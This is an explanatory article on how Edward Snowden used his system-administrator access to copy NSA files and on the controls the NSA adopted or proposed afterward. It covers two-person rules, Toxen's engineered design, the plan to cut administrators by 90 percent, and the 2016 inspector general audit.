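# NSA controls on system administrators after the Snowden disclosures

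## What could an NSA system administrator do in 2013, and how did Snowden use it?

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, is the US signals intelligence agency. It intercepts and analyzes foreign communications and helps defend American military networks. Its headquarters are at Fort Meade, Maryland, and it has field sites elsewhere, including one in Hawaii. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the Hawaii site, had copied over roughly ten months. For most of that time he worked as a system administrator, one of the people who keep the agency's computers running. In response, the NSA changed what its administrators could do alone, how many of them it planned to keep and how closely it watched them.

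### Clearances, contractors and privileged access

Anyone who works on the NSA's classified networks must have a security clearance, the government's formal decision that a person may see secrets up to a given level. The highest level is Top Secret. Much of the NSA's material is also restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a category that protects intelligence sources and methods. Many people with these clearances are contractors, employed by private companies to work on NSA systems, often inside NSA buildings. In Hawaii, Snowden worked for the computer company Dell and then the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

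In principle, someone with a clearance also needs a work reason to see a particular document. On the NSA's intranet in 2013, that requirement did little to limit access. The memoranda, slides, reports and court orders that Snowden leaked had all been in a file-sharing area where analysts could read and discuss them. Anyone with a Top Secret/SCI clearance could get in, an official told NPR for *Officials: Edward Snowden's Leaks Were Masked By Job Duties* (2013), a report carried by the San Diego station KPBS. Access was deliberately broad because, before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies had failed to combine what each of them knew, and wider sharing was part of the remedy.

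A system administrator maintains, configures and operates computer systems. The job can include moving a server's files, restoring a colleague's lost folder or installing a program for a whole office, so administrators can reach data that ordinary users cannot. Privileged access means access rights well beyond those an ordinary user needs, and anyone who holds them is a privileged user, administrator or not. One administrator's work could affect several NSA sites at once. In June 2012, about three months into his Hawaii job, Snowden installed a software patch on a group of servers that supported NSA field sites. The servers crashed and several sites lost network access, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016).

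The NSA keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet, so an insider cannot simply email stolen files to a newspaper. The files have to leave the building on paper or on removable media such as USB drives and discs. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with authorized access will use it, knowingly or not, to do harm. A privileged user with a working USB port is close to the worst case, because that person already has the access an outside attacker would have to gain.

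### From file transfers to mass copying

The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, produced the fullest official account of what Snowden did. Its staff spent two years on the review, and its members adopted it unanimously in September 2016 (*Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report*, 2016). The committee released a declassified version that December, after the government had blacked out much of it. The Intercept (2016), a news site that two recipients of Snowden's documents co-founded, pointed out that the redactions cover much of the explanation of how he took the files.

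A University of Maryland research center sponsored Snowden for a Top Secret clearance in 2005. He worked for the CIA, first as a contractor and then as an employee, and moved to NSA contract work in 2009. A periodic reinvestigation in 2011 found nothing against him, though a later government review judged it incomplete. At the end of March 2012 he arrived in Hawaii as a Dell system administrator in the NSA site's technical support office. His job included moving large numbers of files between SharePoint servers, which run Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organization.

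The committee dates the first unauthorized mass downloads to July 12, 2012. Snowden used two ordinary programs, wget and DownThemAll!, which the NSA already had on its classified networks for legitimate administrative work. These programs, often called scraping tools, automatically download everything on a list of web addresses, even over slow or unstable connections. Sometimes he wrote a short script to produce the list. If an internal site numbered its pages in order, for instance, the script could count upward to list them all. According to the committee, he took whatever was on internal NSA networks and the classified web pages of other intelligence agencies, and did not select documents on surveillance or privacy at this stage.

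He then went beyond shared pages, using his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, which are private folders on a central server, and copy what interested him. The number of people affected is redacted in the published text. Some of them were involved in deciding on a job he had applied for, and he searched their drives for personnel files and papers about the hiring decision. This is the clearest case in the review of him using privileged access to do something that a clearance alone would not have allowed.

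Even an administrator could not open everything, so Snowden also used other people's access. The committee found that he asked several co-workers for their security credentials to reach information that his own account could not. MPR News' *NSA: Snowden didn't act alone* (2014) describes one case, which became public in early 2014 through an NSA memo to Congress. A civilian employee told the FBI that he had let Snowden use his digital certificate, an encrypted key that identifies its holder to the network, to reach classified information on NSANet, the agency's internal network. The employee typed in the password himself, and according to the memo, Snowden captured it without his knowledge and used it to reach still more information. The employee, who did not know that Snowden meant to disclose anything, lost his clearance and resigned.

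At first Snowden saved what he collected on his own network drive. In 2012 a fellow system administrator noticed that the drive held far more than most people's and asked him what he was doing. Snowden said he was downloading system patches, which was part of his job.

Snowden still had to get the copies off the network, and the type of computer on his desk mattered. NSA Hawaii was moving from "thick clients", ordinary desktop computers, to "thin clients", which give the user a display and a keyboard while servers elsewhere do the computing and hold the data. Snowden knew that the network logged every action on a connected thick client and that an attempt to remove data would alert security staff. In late August 2012 he asked for a hybrid that the site called "thin-on-thick", a physical desktop computer that only ran a virtual one. He needed no special approval because the hybrids were common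 in Hawaii. The NSA had recently bought many desktops and could use them this way without paying for new thin clients.

The committee states that this arrangement gave Snowden a loophole, and that it found no evidence that the NSA had known of the weakness. The public version omits the sentences that would explain the loophole. A footnote cites an NSA document titled "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive", which suggests that his machine could write to removable media, but the published text gives no further detail.

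In late March 2013 Snowden moved to Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst for the NSA center that helps defend military networks. The new job gave him access to more documents but not a thin-on-thick workstation, so he drove twenty minutes to his former building after hours and used the one at his old desk to take the files out. His new duties didn't require these visits, and he no longer worked there as an administrator, but he could still enter the building and use the machine.

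On May 15 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical reasons, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on June 3, the first working day after the leave ended. It reported him to NSA security on June 5, the day the first story appeared. Snowden flew on to Moscow on June 23. He was still living there in October 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026), a news item about his family's Russian citizenship.

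### Why nothing stopped him

Snowden copied files in bulk for ten months from a network that recorded its users' actions. In September 2013, the NSA's chief technology officer, Lonny Anderson, and a second official told NPR that he was able to do this mainly because his job masked the leak. His duties included moving especially sensitive documents from the file-sharing area to a more secure place. People saw him handling secret documents as part of his work, but the officials said his supervisors did not realize he was also making copies.

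The automatic checks failed for the same reason. Software that looks for abnormal network traffic has to be set against a baseline, and very large transfers are normal for an administrator who moves files between servers all day. The committee reports that this is why Snowden's copying within the network set off no alert. His answer to the colleague who asked about his storage was also plausible because it described something an administrator would do, and the colleague seems not to have asked further.

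Hawaii was also less well defended than headquarters, as James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged to senators in February 2014. A Reuters story carried by Firstpost, *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), reported that the site lacked the newest anti-leak software, which other government facilities were already installing to detect attempts to access or download data without permission. An official said the main reason was that the site did not have enough bandwidth to run it properly. It is hard to say how much the software would have helped. It might have caught Snowden's searches of colleagues' drives, which his job did not require, but probably not the transfers between servers, which looked routine to everyone else.

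Officials disagreed about how skilled he was. Clapper told the senators that Snowden was "pretty skilled at staying below the radar". The second official in the NPR interviews thought that he "wasn't that clever", and the committee wrote that none of his methods for gathering files required advanced computer skills. Both views seem partly right. Snowden collected the files fairly openly, with tools that any administrator would know. To take them off the network, he had to know what the auditing software recorded and on which machines, which administrators learn in the ordinary course of their work.

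### What Snowden and his critics dispute

Nearly all of this comes from the government's side. The committee chose not to interview Snowden, or anyone the Justice Department might call as a witness at his trial, to avoid disturbing a prosecution. Its staff interviewed intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's NSA co-workers and supervisors, but did not speak to those people directly. The review's account of the copying relies heavily on an October 2014 NSA paper about his methods, which drew on the agency's own forensic work. The sequence of events is therefore the NSA's reconstruction, reported by a committee that was openly hostile to Snowden.

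The number of documents Snowden took is the least certain part of the account. The review puts it at more than 1.5 million, from NSANet and from a Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. This is the government's figure, and the committee's own press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), calls it an estimate. Earlier figures varied. The October 2013 Reuters story gave tens of thousands of documents. By February 2014, investigators were giving The New York Times a figure of about 1.7 million files, according to Democracy Now!'s *Snowden Used Cheap Software to Take NSA Docs* (2014). That same week, MPR News reported that top officials admitted they did not know the number.

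Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received NSA documents from Snowden, explained why it is hard to tell how many he took in *The House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Very Bad Snowden Report* (2016), an essay for the Century Foundation, a think tank. He quoted Michael Flynn, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" everything Snowden could reach. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time of the leak, had said that the agency could count only what Snowden touched and may have downloaded. So 1.5 million is best read as near an upper bound on the number of documents he handled, not a count of those he carried out of the building or gave to reporters. By August 2016, press outlets had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of that total, or fewer than 1,500 documents.

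The review says that the figure of 1.5 million documents excludes 374,000 blank ones from an Army message system. Marcy Wheeler, who writes the national security blog emptywheel, was therefore wrong to criticize the figure in *Working Thread* (2016), her page-by-page commentary on the review, on the grounds that a fifth of the documents were blank.

Reuters reported that Snowden may have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues in Hawaii to give him their logins. In a public question-and-answer session covered in ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014), he called that report simply wrong and said he had neither stolen a password nor tricked "an army of co-workers". The NSA's memo of the following month concerns one employee's certificate and password, while the committee later referred to "several" colleagues. On the published evidence, the single case is fairly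 solid because an employee admitted his part in it to the FBI, but the figure of 20 to 25 comes only from an unidentified source.

The start date matters to the committee because Snowden has said his breaking point came later, with Clapper's testimony to Congress in March 2013. Wheeler reports Snowden's reply that the July 2012 downloads were part of transferring documents for work, and that he used wget to move files from Maryland to Hawaii. The public record does not settle this. If he is right, the point about masking becomes stronger, because he would have used the same tool for authorized and unauthorized copying within the same few months, and the log entries for both would look alike.

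Gellman also doubts the committee's claim that Snowden passed a test for a job in the NSA's hacking unit because he had found the answers among the documents he took. Gellman wrote that new military recruits take the same exam and that Snowden had years of experience. The committee's full review, published three months after Gellman's essay, bases the claim on a magazine interview with the NSA's deputy director. Most of Gellman's other objections concern Snowden's schooling, his Army discharge and his time at the CIA. They are a reason to be wary of how the committee portrays Snowden, but they largely don't affect its account of the scraping tools, the personal drives and the workstation. When Snowden complained that the review was full of "obvious falsehoods", he pointed to Gellman's reporting.

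### Three simple controls

Late in the review, the committee names three "relatively simple" changes that it judges would have dramatically cut the number of files Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether. Each change addresses a particular step in the theft.

Automatic detection of the malicious use of scraping tools such as wget would have applied to Snowden's bulk downloads. Malicious use was hard to distinguish from legitimate use, because administrators had these tools for good reasons and the volume of his transfers did not reveal misuse. A script that requests every numbered page of an internal site, or a support technician's account that collects pages from other agencies, is a more promising signal than volume.

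The committee also favored physically disabling removable media on the workstations of staff who had no work reason to use them. This is the simplest of the three measures, and it does not depend on anyone noticing suspicious activity. Snowden could still have collected files on the network, but he would have had far fewer ways to take them home. The measure's effectiveness depends on who counts as having a work reason. System administrators have a stronger case than most staff for keeping a working port, so a site that granted exceptions freely would probably have given him one.

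The committee's solution for people who keep a port for removable media was two-person control, which would prevent anyone from moving data to such media without a second authorized person taking part. The NSA included this on its list of 40 security initiatives after the leak. The rule would have applied to Snowden when he was at his old desk after hours, copying files that his new job gave him no reason to use in that building. Its weakness is that it depends on the second person's judgment. In 2012, a fellow administrator had looked at Snowden's overfull drive and asked him about it, but accepted an ordinary-sounding answer about patches.

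## How does a two-person rule work, and what did the NSA apply it to?

A two-person rule allows a sensitive action only when two authorized people take part. According to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?*, NSA director Keith Alexander said on ABC's *This Week* on June 23, 2013, less than three weeks after the first Snowden story, that the agency was adopting such a rule for its system administrators. The NSA had at least 1,000 system administrators at the time.

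The government's formal definition, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *two-person control*, requires at least two authorized people to watch and control the material at all times. Each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task and must know the security requirements. A guard who stands beside an administrator but can't follow the commands on the screen does not meet this standard. Two-stage authentication, the NSA's term for requiring administrators to prove their identity through at least two separate sources, does not meet it either, because an administrator who has logged in that way can still act alone.

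### From bank vaults to cipher keys

*Two-Person Control*, a history for Sandia National Laboratories (Pedersen, 2017), traces the two-person rule to the financial industry, which used it to protect assets and limit liability. The basic form is a vault that opens only with two keys or two combinations, held by different people. Pedersen calls this engineered control, because the lock itself stops a person acting alone. In human control, the barrier is a procedure, which works only as long as people follow it.

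People who handle nuclear weapons also work under a two-person rule, because a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, called the practice routine and noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. Signs in missile silos mark "no lone zones", where nobody may be alone.

The closest precedent for the NSA was the US Navy's two-person control of cryptographic keys, the secret values that military equipment uses to encrypt and decrypt messages. The Navy adopted this control after John Walker, a chief warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. The security technologist Bruce Schneier recalled the case in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (2013), when Alexander announced his plan.

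Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on Schneier's post, explained why the comparison is imperfect. Key material is a physical object that people move through a guarded building by a fixed procedure, so a second person can check the work by watching. System administrators often have to fix problems that have no set procedure. They also work with files, which anyone with access can easily copy without anything going missing.

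### What the NSA put under the rule

Officials used "two-man rule" loosely in 2013 and 2014, for at least three kinds of action.

The NSA applied the two-person rule to copying data, among other activities. In July 2013 Alexander said that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The NSA's list of security initiatives describes a narrower rule, two-person control over transfers to removable media. The agency allows only certain people, called data transfer agents, to move data on or off a system this way, and the rule requires a second person when files leave the network.

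Alexander also said that the server rooms were now locked and that only teams of two could enter. The NSA calls this two-person access. It protects against someone removing a disk or plugging a device directly into a server. It would have done little to stop Snowden, who worked from a desk. Inspectors later found that the agency had not secured its server racks consistently.

The third kind of action was changing the software that runs the machines. Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, described the planned process to NPR's David Welna in 2014. An administrator who needs to work on a server must badge into the room with a colleague. Someone else must then issue the key to the locked server rack. To change the operating software, the administrator must call another person. Anderson described this as "a series of two different people", rather than one fixed pair.

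A thief would therefore have to get past several colleagues in turn, which is harder than gaining the trust of one. However, each colleague sees only part of the job. The person who hands over the key knows that someone opened a rack, but not what happened at the keyboard afterward.

Welna summarized the plan as requiring two people to access a classified document, but the steps Anderson described are narrower. They cover rooms, racks and software and don't apply to someone who opens a shared page from a desk, so Snowden's bulk downloads inside the network would not have required a second person. The process was also unfinished. Anderson said the agency was "not completely there yet", and Alexander had warned a year earlier that it had about 15,000 sites to fix. He expected the Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies to adopt the locked, two-person server rooms after the NSA had tried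 them.

Congress made the plan an instruction in a classified annex to the report on the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2014. The annex directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to all system administrators in Tier 3, the highest tier, and to some in Tier 2. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review lists this order and three related instructions to the Director of National Intelligence. He was to report on his efforts to lead the other agencies toward a similar rule or similar safeguards, try to reduce the number of Tier 3 administrators, and make tier ratings consistent across agencies.

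The last of these matters because, if the rule depends on a person's tier, an agency can exempt a job by rating it one level lower, without changing what its holder can do. Such a rule also misses people who change jobs. By the spring of 2013 Snowden was an analyst, so an order about administrators would not have covered his last round of copying.

### How the rule stops a lone thief, and how it fails

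The rule works best against someone acting alone and in secret. That person has to recruit a partner, deceive one or find a way around the check, and each of these risks exposure. Some would-be thieves will give up, since people are less likely to do something dishonest while a colleague is watching.

The effectiveness of a two-person rule depends heavily on whether the second person examines each request. Suppose an agency requires approval every time someone copies files to a USB drive, but the approvers examine only 5 percent of requests and approve the rest without looking. A thief who needs only one request has a 5 percent chance of being caught. A thief who needs 20 requests has about a 36 percent chance (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times) that none will be examined, and so about a 64 percent chance of being caught. If the approvers examined 20 percent of requests, that thief's chance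 of being caught would rise to almost 99 percent.

So even lazy checking can catch someone who steals little by little, but the example relies on favorable assumptions. It treats the checks as independent and assumes that an approver who looks will recognize a theft. It also ignores the size of each request. If one approval covers a whole drive, a thief may need only one, so the agency has to limit how much each request can move. The agency can also lose files before it catches the thief, since there is about a 60 percent chance that the first ten batches leave before anyone looks.

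The thief may also know which approvers check. Suppose the 5 percent comes from one careful approver in twenty, who reads everything, while the other nineteen read nothing. A thief who can choose the approver will avoid the careful one. Assigning approvers at random would remove that choice.

Inattention is a well-documented problem even in places with far more at stake than a routine file transfer. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences in 2012 at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores weapons-grade uranium, setting off several detectors on the way. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. An administrator who approves dozens of legitimate requests a day could easily grow tired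 of checking them too.

An attentive partner can still be fooled, as Snowden's colleague was by the answer about patches. Another commenter on Schneier's post, who signed as Nick P, pointed out that an administrator can slip in a harmless-looking command while the partner is distracted. He thought the partner would need equal knowledge of the system and could never leave the administrator alone, which is close to the NIST definition.

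When a computer enforces the two-person rule by checking that two accounts have approved an action, anyone with a colleague's credentials can give both approvals. This was a practical risk at the NSA because Snowden had captured at least one colleague's password. Requiring the colleague to be physically present or to give a fingerprint makes this much harder.

Administrators pose a further problem because they maintain the computers that enforce the rule. As Route Fifty noted, they can often alter the logs that record their own actions. An administrator who can also add a name to the list of approvers, create a second account or turn off the check can act alone. The approval system therefore needs its own administrators from a separate team, and changes to it should also require two people.

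Finally, both people may take part in the theft. According to Bunn and Sagan, conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Criminals can defeat a two-person rule by coercing both people. Pedersen opens his history with two robberies of this kind. In 1983 robbers entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. An employee had told the robbers which two. They doused both men with a flammable liquid until they gave in, and left with three tons of gold. In 2004 a gang took control of the homes of two Northern Bank officials in Northern Ireland, threatened their families and forced the officials to open the vault,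 which held £26.5 million in cash. In both cases the rule worked as designed, and it determined whom the criminals had to control.

### Toxen's argument that older systems had solved this

Bob Toxen, who writes on Linux security, argued in *The NSA and Snowden* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2014) that the NSA had no excuse. Techniques for stopping a rogue administrator had existed for 30 years, he wrote, and the NSA itself had set them out in the Orange Book, a standard for computers that hold secrets at several levels of classification.

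In Toxen's account, an Orange Book system never relies on a single trusted administrator. A person in the first role can request a change, such as a new user account or wider access for an existing one, but can't approve it. The request waits in a queue until someone in the second role, who can't make requests, approves it. This keeps administrators from quietly granting themselves new powers.

This would have limited what Snowden could do to accounts, but it would not have stopped him from copying pages that he was already allowed to read. For that, Toxen proposed a way of moving files that uses public-key encryption, in which one key locks a file and only a different, secret key can unlock it. Suppose Snowden has to carry files from one computer to another on a USB drive:

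1. He logs in to a special program, the only software on the source computer that can write to the drive. It makes him name another administrator, whom Toxen calls Julia, and refuses his own key.
2. The program locks the files with Julia's public key and writes them to the drive.
3. At the destination, a matching program moves the locked files into Julia's account.
4. Julia unlocks them with her passphrase and either a fingerprint or a badge, then puts them where they belong.

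Under Toxen's proposal, Snowden could have taken the drive home but couldn't have opened its files. The people who carry data would have no administrative control over either computer, so they couldn't tamper with the programs, and administrators would be barred from carrying data. Toxen also wanted two locks on each server cage, with different people holding the keys, and a separate team to manage the fingerprint records.

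The design is persuasive because it relies on engineered controls rather than a colleague's alertness. It works even if Julia suspects nothing and isn't in the room. It also deals with borrowed passwords and with administrators who can rewrite the rules, the two weaknesses that matter most on a computer network. It does not protect against a dishonest Julia or stop someone from displaying files and photographing them, which Toxen himself mentioned.

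Toxen is less convincing on how easy this would have been. He wrote that many of his readers could produce the transfer programs in a day or two, which may be true, but the programs are safe only on operating systems that enforce the separation of roles. Robinson's comment on Schneier's post suggests why the NSA might not have had such systems. He wrote that specialized secure systems existed, but commercial products replaced them in the 1980s and 1990s because they were cheaper. Security then moved to the outer edge of the computer or network, and administrators work inside that edge. The ideas were old, as Toxen says, but applying them in 2013 would probably have meant rebuilding much of the network.

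### Experiments on shared decisions

No published experiment tests a two-person rule on NSA administrators. The nearest evidence comes from economists who study corruption. They call the same idea the four-eyes principle, which means that two officials must agree before either can act. Anti-corruption bodies commonly recommend it.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the principle on 192 participants at the University of Munich. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units of experimental money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. The official could reject the bribe or keep it. An official who kept it then chose whether to do the briber a favor, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from "the public", meaning either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The groups stayed together for ten rounds.

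One official decided alone in half of the sessions, and two decided together in the rest. The two first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute, and if that failed too, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

If paired officials decided independently, this veto should have cut corruption sharply. Officials who decided alone completed a corrupt deal 25 percent of the time, so two independent officials with the same habits would both agree only about 6 percent of the time. But the pairs completed 47 percent of the possible deals when each official received the full bribe, and 42 percent when they split it.

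Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better than single officials at making money. An official who returned favors could expect larger bribes in later rounds, and members of a pair were quicker to see this and to talk each other out of scruples. Pairs were more likely than single officials to do the favor when the bribe was large. Later work leaves the role of conversation in doubt. Horten (2018), in a student seminar paper titled *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who couldn't, and found no significant effect. In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, the economist Johann Graf Lambsdorff lists the four-eyes principle among six examples of anti-corruption practice that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

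These results are a poor guide to how someone like Snowden would behave. Schikora's participants earned between 4 and 25 euros and did not risk prison. The instructions did not mention corruption, and the main comparison between single officials and pairs with equal incentives used only 40 groups. The most important difference is that both officials profited from every bribe, while a leaker who acts on conviction has nothing comparable to offer a colleague and would have to reveal the plan to find out whether the colleague agreed.

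The experiment is more relevant to paid spies such as Walker, whose buyers could have paid two people. It also suggests that fixed pairs are a mistake, because the officials in Munich had ten rounds in which to learn that cooperating was profitable. Nick P proposed moving staff between teams every few months for this reason. Anderson's chain of different people would have a similar effect, as long as the same few colleagues did not always respond.

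### Sagan on why more people can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials rushed to add guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes the three mechanisms behind his warning.

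Common-mode error is a fault in one part that brings down the whole system. An extra engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all its power, but it is also one more engine that can catch fire. Similarly, every extra guard is one more person who might be working for the enemy. Social shirking means that people take less care when they believe someone else will do the job. Overcompensation means that people take bigger risks when they feel better protected.

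Shirking is the most obvious danger of a two-person rule, and it also affects whole offices. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, two FBI-led task forces knew of his emails to a suspected terrorist. Bunn and Sagan report that neither was monitoring his messages and that each believed the other was.

How much shirking weakens security is disputed. Sagan illustrated the effect with a model in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn replied that no public data supported these figures. If each new guard instead reduced the others' effectiveness to 85 percent of its previous level, the force would improve greatly as guards were added, then decline slowly without ever collapsing.

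The disagreement matters less for a two-person rule than it seems. Even with Sagan's numbers, a second guard helps. One guard would stop an intruder 75 percent of the time. Two guards would each be only 60 percent effective, but if either could stop the intruder independently, together they would succeed 84 percent of the time. A third guard would add nothing. The figures are invented and concern armed attackers, so they show only that some shirking doesn't automatically cancel the benefit of a second person.

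Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a guarded site to test the three mechanisms. Infiltration by disloyal guards made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire, but it left so little margin that infiltration could easily make it backfire. The simulation uses Sagan's assumptions and no field data, so it can show that his argument is coherent but not how often such failures happen.

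Common-mode error points to a tension in the NSA's plans. If an agency hires a second administrator to watch each existing one, it doubles the number of people with privileged access, any of whom might be the next thief. At the same time, the NSA was promising to cut its administrators by 90 percent.

### The cost of a second person

Schneier called two-person control effective but expensive, and an easy step for the NSA to take while it worked out what it really needed to do. A month later, he wrote in *Protecting Against Leakers* that it "can double personnel costs". Toxen thought the expense was trivial. He put the NSA's workforce at about 40,000 employees and perhaps 40,000 contractors, so adding 1,000 administrators to watch the existing 1,000 would increase the payroll by roughly 1 percent. The two estimates are compatible because Schneier's covers only the work done under the rule,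 while Toxen's covers the whole agency.

Neither figure includes delay. A server that fails at night stays down until a second qualified person arrives. Petréa Mitchell, another reader of Schneier's blog, predicted that supervisors would see two people on a one-person job and press them to split up, or that one would work while the other played with a phone.

William Binney, a former NSA technical director, told Welna that the plan was "a crazy way to do it". He wanted software that recorded every keystroke, since people fall asleep and need bathroom breaks. Anderson replied that keystroke monitoring would not have stopped Snowden either, but he conceded that the agency lacked the resources for its staff to watch one another continuously, and said that trying would "bring the agency to its knees".

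A two-person rule is practical when it covers only actions that are both rare and dangerous. If each of 1,000 administrators made three such requests a week, and each request took ten minutes of a colleague's time, reviewing them would take 500 hours a week, the work of about 12 or 13 full-time staff. Watching every administrator constantly would take another 1,000 staff. Reviewers are also more likely to read each request when they have few of them.

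Temporary privileges fit this approach well. Route Fifty described systems that grant an administrator extra access for one task and revoke it when the task is finished. A colleague can then ask what the access is for each time an administrator requests it. Dave Frymier, the chief information security officer of the technology company Unisys, told the site that the two-person rule was expensive but "one of the better solutions to the problem".

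The hard part of a two-person rule is deciding which actions count as dangerous. Copying files to a USB drive and changing who can approve requests clearly count. Searching a colleague's network drive is harder to classify, because administrators do it legitimately whenever someone loses a file. If the rule doesn't cover these searches, an administrator can collect material alone for months, and a second person can object only when the administrator tries to remove the files.

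## Did the NSA carry out its plan, including the 90 percent cut in administrators?

The NSA also planned to employ fewer system administrators, which would make a two-person rule easier to apply. On June 18, 2013, Keith Alexander told the House Intelligence Committee that the agency had "on the order of 1,000 system administrators", most of them contractors (The Washington Times, 2013). He added that the NSA was considering reducing that number, according to Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013).

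On August 8, NSA director Keith Alexander told a cybersecurity conference in New York that the agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent", though "not fast enough", according to a Reuters story carried by The Fiscal Times. Starting from 1,000 administrators, such a cut would leave about 100. The press reports give no firm deadline, and The Washington Times (2013) wrote only that the positions would go "in coming years".

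No public record appears to confirm that the NSA cut its administrators by 90 percent. The closest evidence comes from Defense Department auditors, who found in 2016 that the number of people with privileged access had risen steadily once the NSA began to register them properly. The government blacked out most of the counts before releasing the audit.

Alexander's promise concerned system administrators. Privileged users are a wider group that also includes network administrators, among others. Data transfer agents are counted separately, and only some of them are privileged users. The number of system administrators could therefore fall without anyone losing privileged access. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog who signed as Herman predicted this in 2013, suggesting that the NSA would fire its administrators and rehire them under another title.

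### Replacing administrators with software

Alexander argued that the NSA had been using people for work that machines probably do better, such as transferring data and securing networks. The agency was moving to a cloud system, a shared pool of storage and computing power that software largely manages. He expected automation to make the networks faster and "more defensible and more secure". The NSA said that it had started this work before Snowden's leaks and had since sped it up.

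The idea fits the Snowden case fairly well. If a program had moved files between servers, Snowden could not have used that work as cover for his own copying, and a person who copied files in bulk would have been easier to notice.

In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), published four days after the speech, Schneier asked whether any administrator believed that software could do 90 percent of the job, or that this would improve security. He argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them, that an agency with so much computing power would need thousands of them, and that some would turn out to be whistleblowers.

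His readers disagreed about whether the cut was feasible. Nick P, who had also commented on the two-person rule, thought software could take over most of the routine work. He cited a demonstration network of 42 workstations and 7 routers. Its engineers described part of the setup in less than three pages, and a program turned that description into about 200 pages of configuration files. To make changes, they edited only the description. People would still have to repair hardware, solve unusual problems and run the systems that controlled other administrators. But he expected so few risky jobs to remain that the NSA could guard them closely.

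Another reader, who signed as sdk, wrote that with modern tools one administrator can look after hundreds or even thousands of servers. The reader added that people with those skills would be hard to hire because private companies had already recruited most of them.

These comments make a large cut look possible, at least for routine work, but it is less clear whether the cut would make the agency safer. A reader named Darryl pointed out that most automation packages let their operators run any command on the machines they manage. Another reader, Scott, expected leaks to become rarer but larger, because each remaining administrator would be responsible for more information.

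These effects could cancel out, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each administrator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing files in a given year and can reach 1 percent of the agency's files. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 63 percent with 1,000 administrators and about 10 percent with 100. But if each of the 100 runs ten times as many machines and can reach 10 percent of the files, a theft can be ten times as large, and the expected loss is the same as with 1,000 administrators.

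Cutting the number of administrators alone would have done little to limit a theft like Snowden's, because he could already reach a very large share of the NSA's shared material. To reduce the expected loss, the agency must also stop administrators from reading everything on the machines they run. A reader of a later Schneier essay, signing as GLD, suggested encrypting documents with keys that only their users hold, so that administrators couldn't open the files they look after.

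Schneier doubted that the NSA could run its computers with a tenth of its administrators, but he supported the goal of having fewer trusted people. Two weeks after his first post, he wrote that the best defense was to limit the number of trusted people an organization needs, and that Alexander was doing this, although too late. He thought the cut addressed only a tiny part of the problem because millions of people in and around the government held clearances.

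### Secure the Net and the 2016 audit

The NSA's wider response was Secure the Net, a program of security initiatives that it began in June 2013. The initiatives fell into three groups: tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data and more oversight of staff. Their number changed over time and was 40 by June 2015, the NSA director's deadline for finishing them all. That month the agency told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

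In a classified annex to the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2016, Congress required the Defense Department's inspector general to assess whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited and had completed every initiative. The resulting audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, is dated August 29, 2016. It became public in 2017 after a freedom of information request, with many passages blacked out.

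The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of the 40 initiatives, chosen because they posed a higher risk to the NSA's ability to control access, guard against insiders and oversee privileged users. Between January and July 2016, its auditors visited the NSA's headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose these sites by statistical sampling, so their findings can't show how common each problem was across the agency. They did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had worked.

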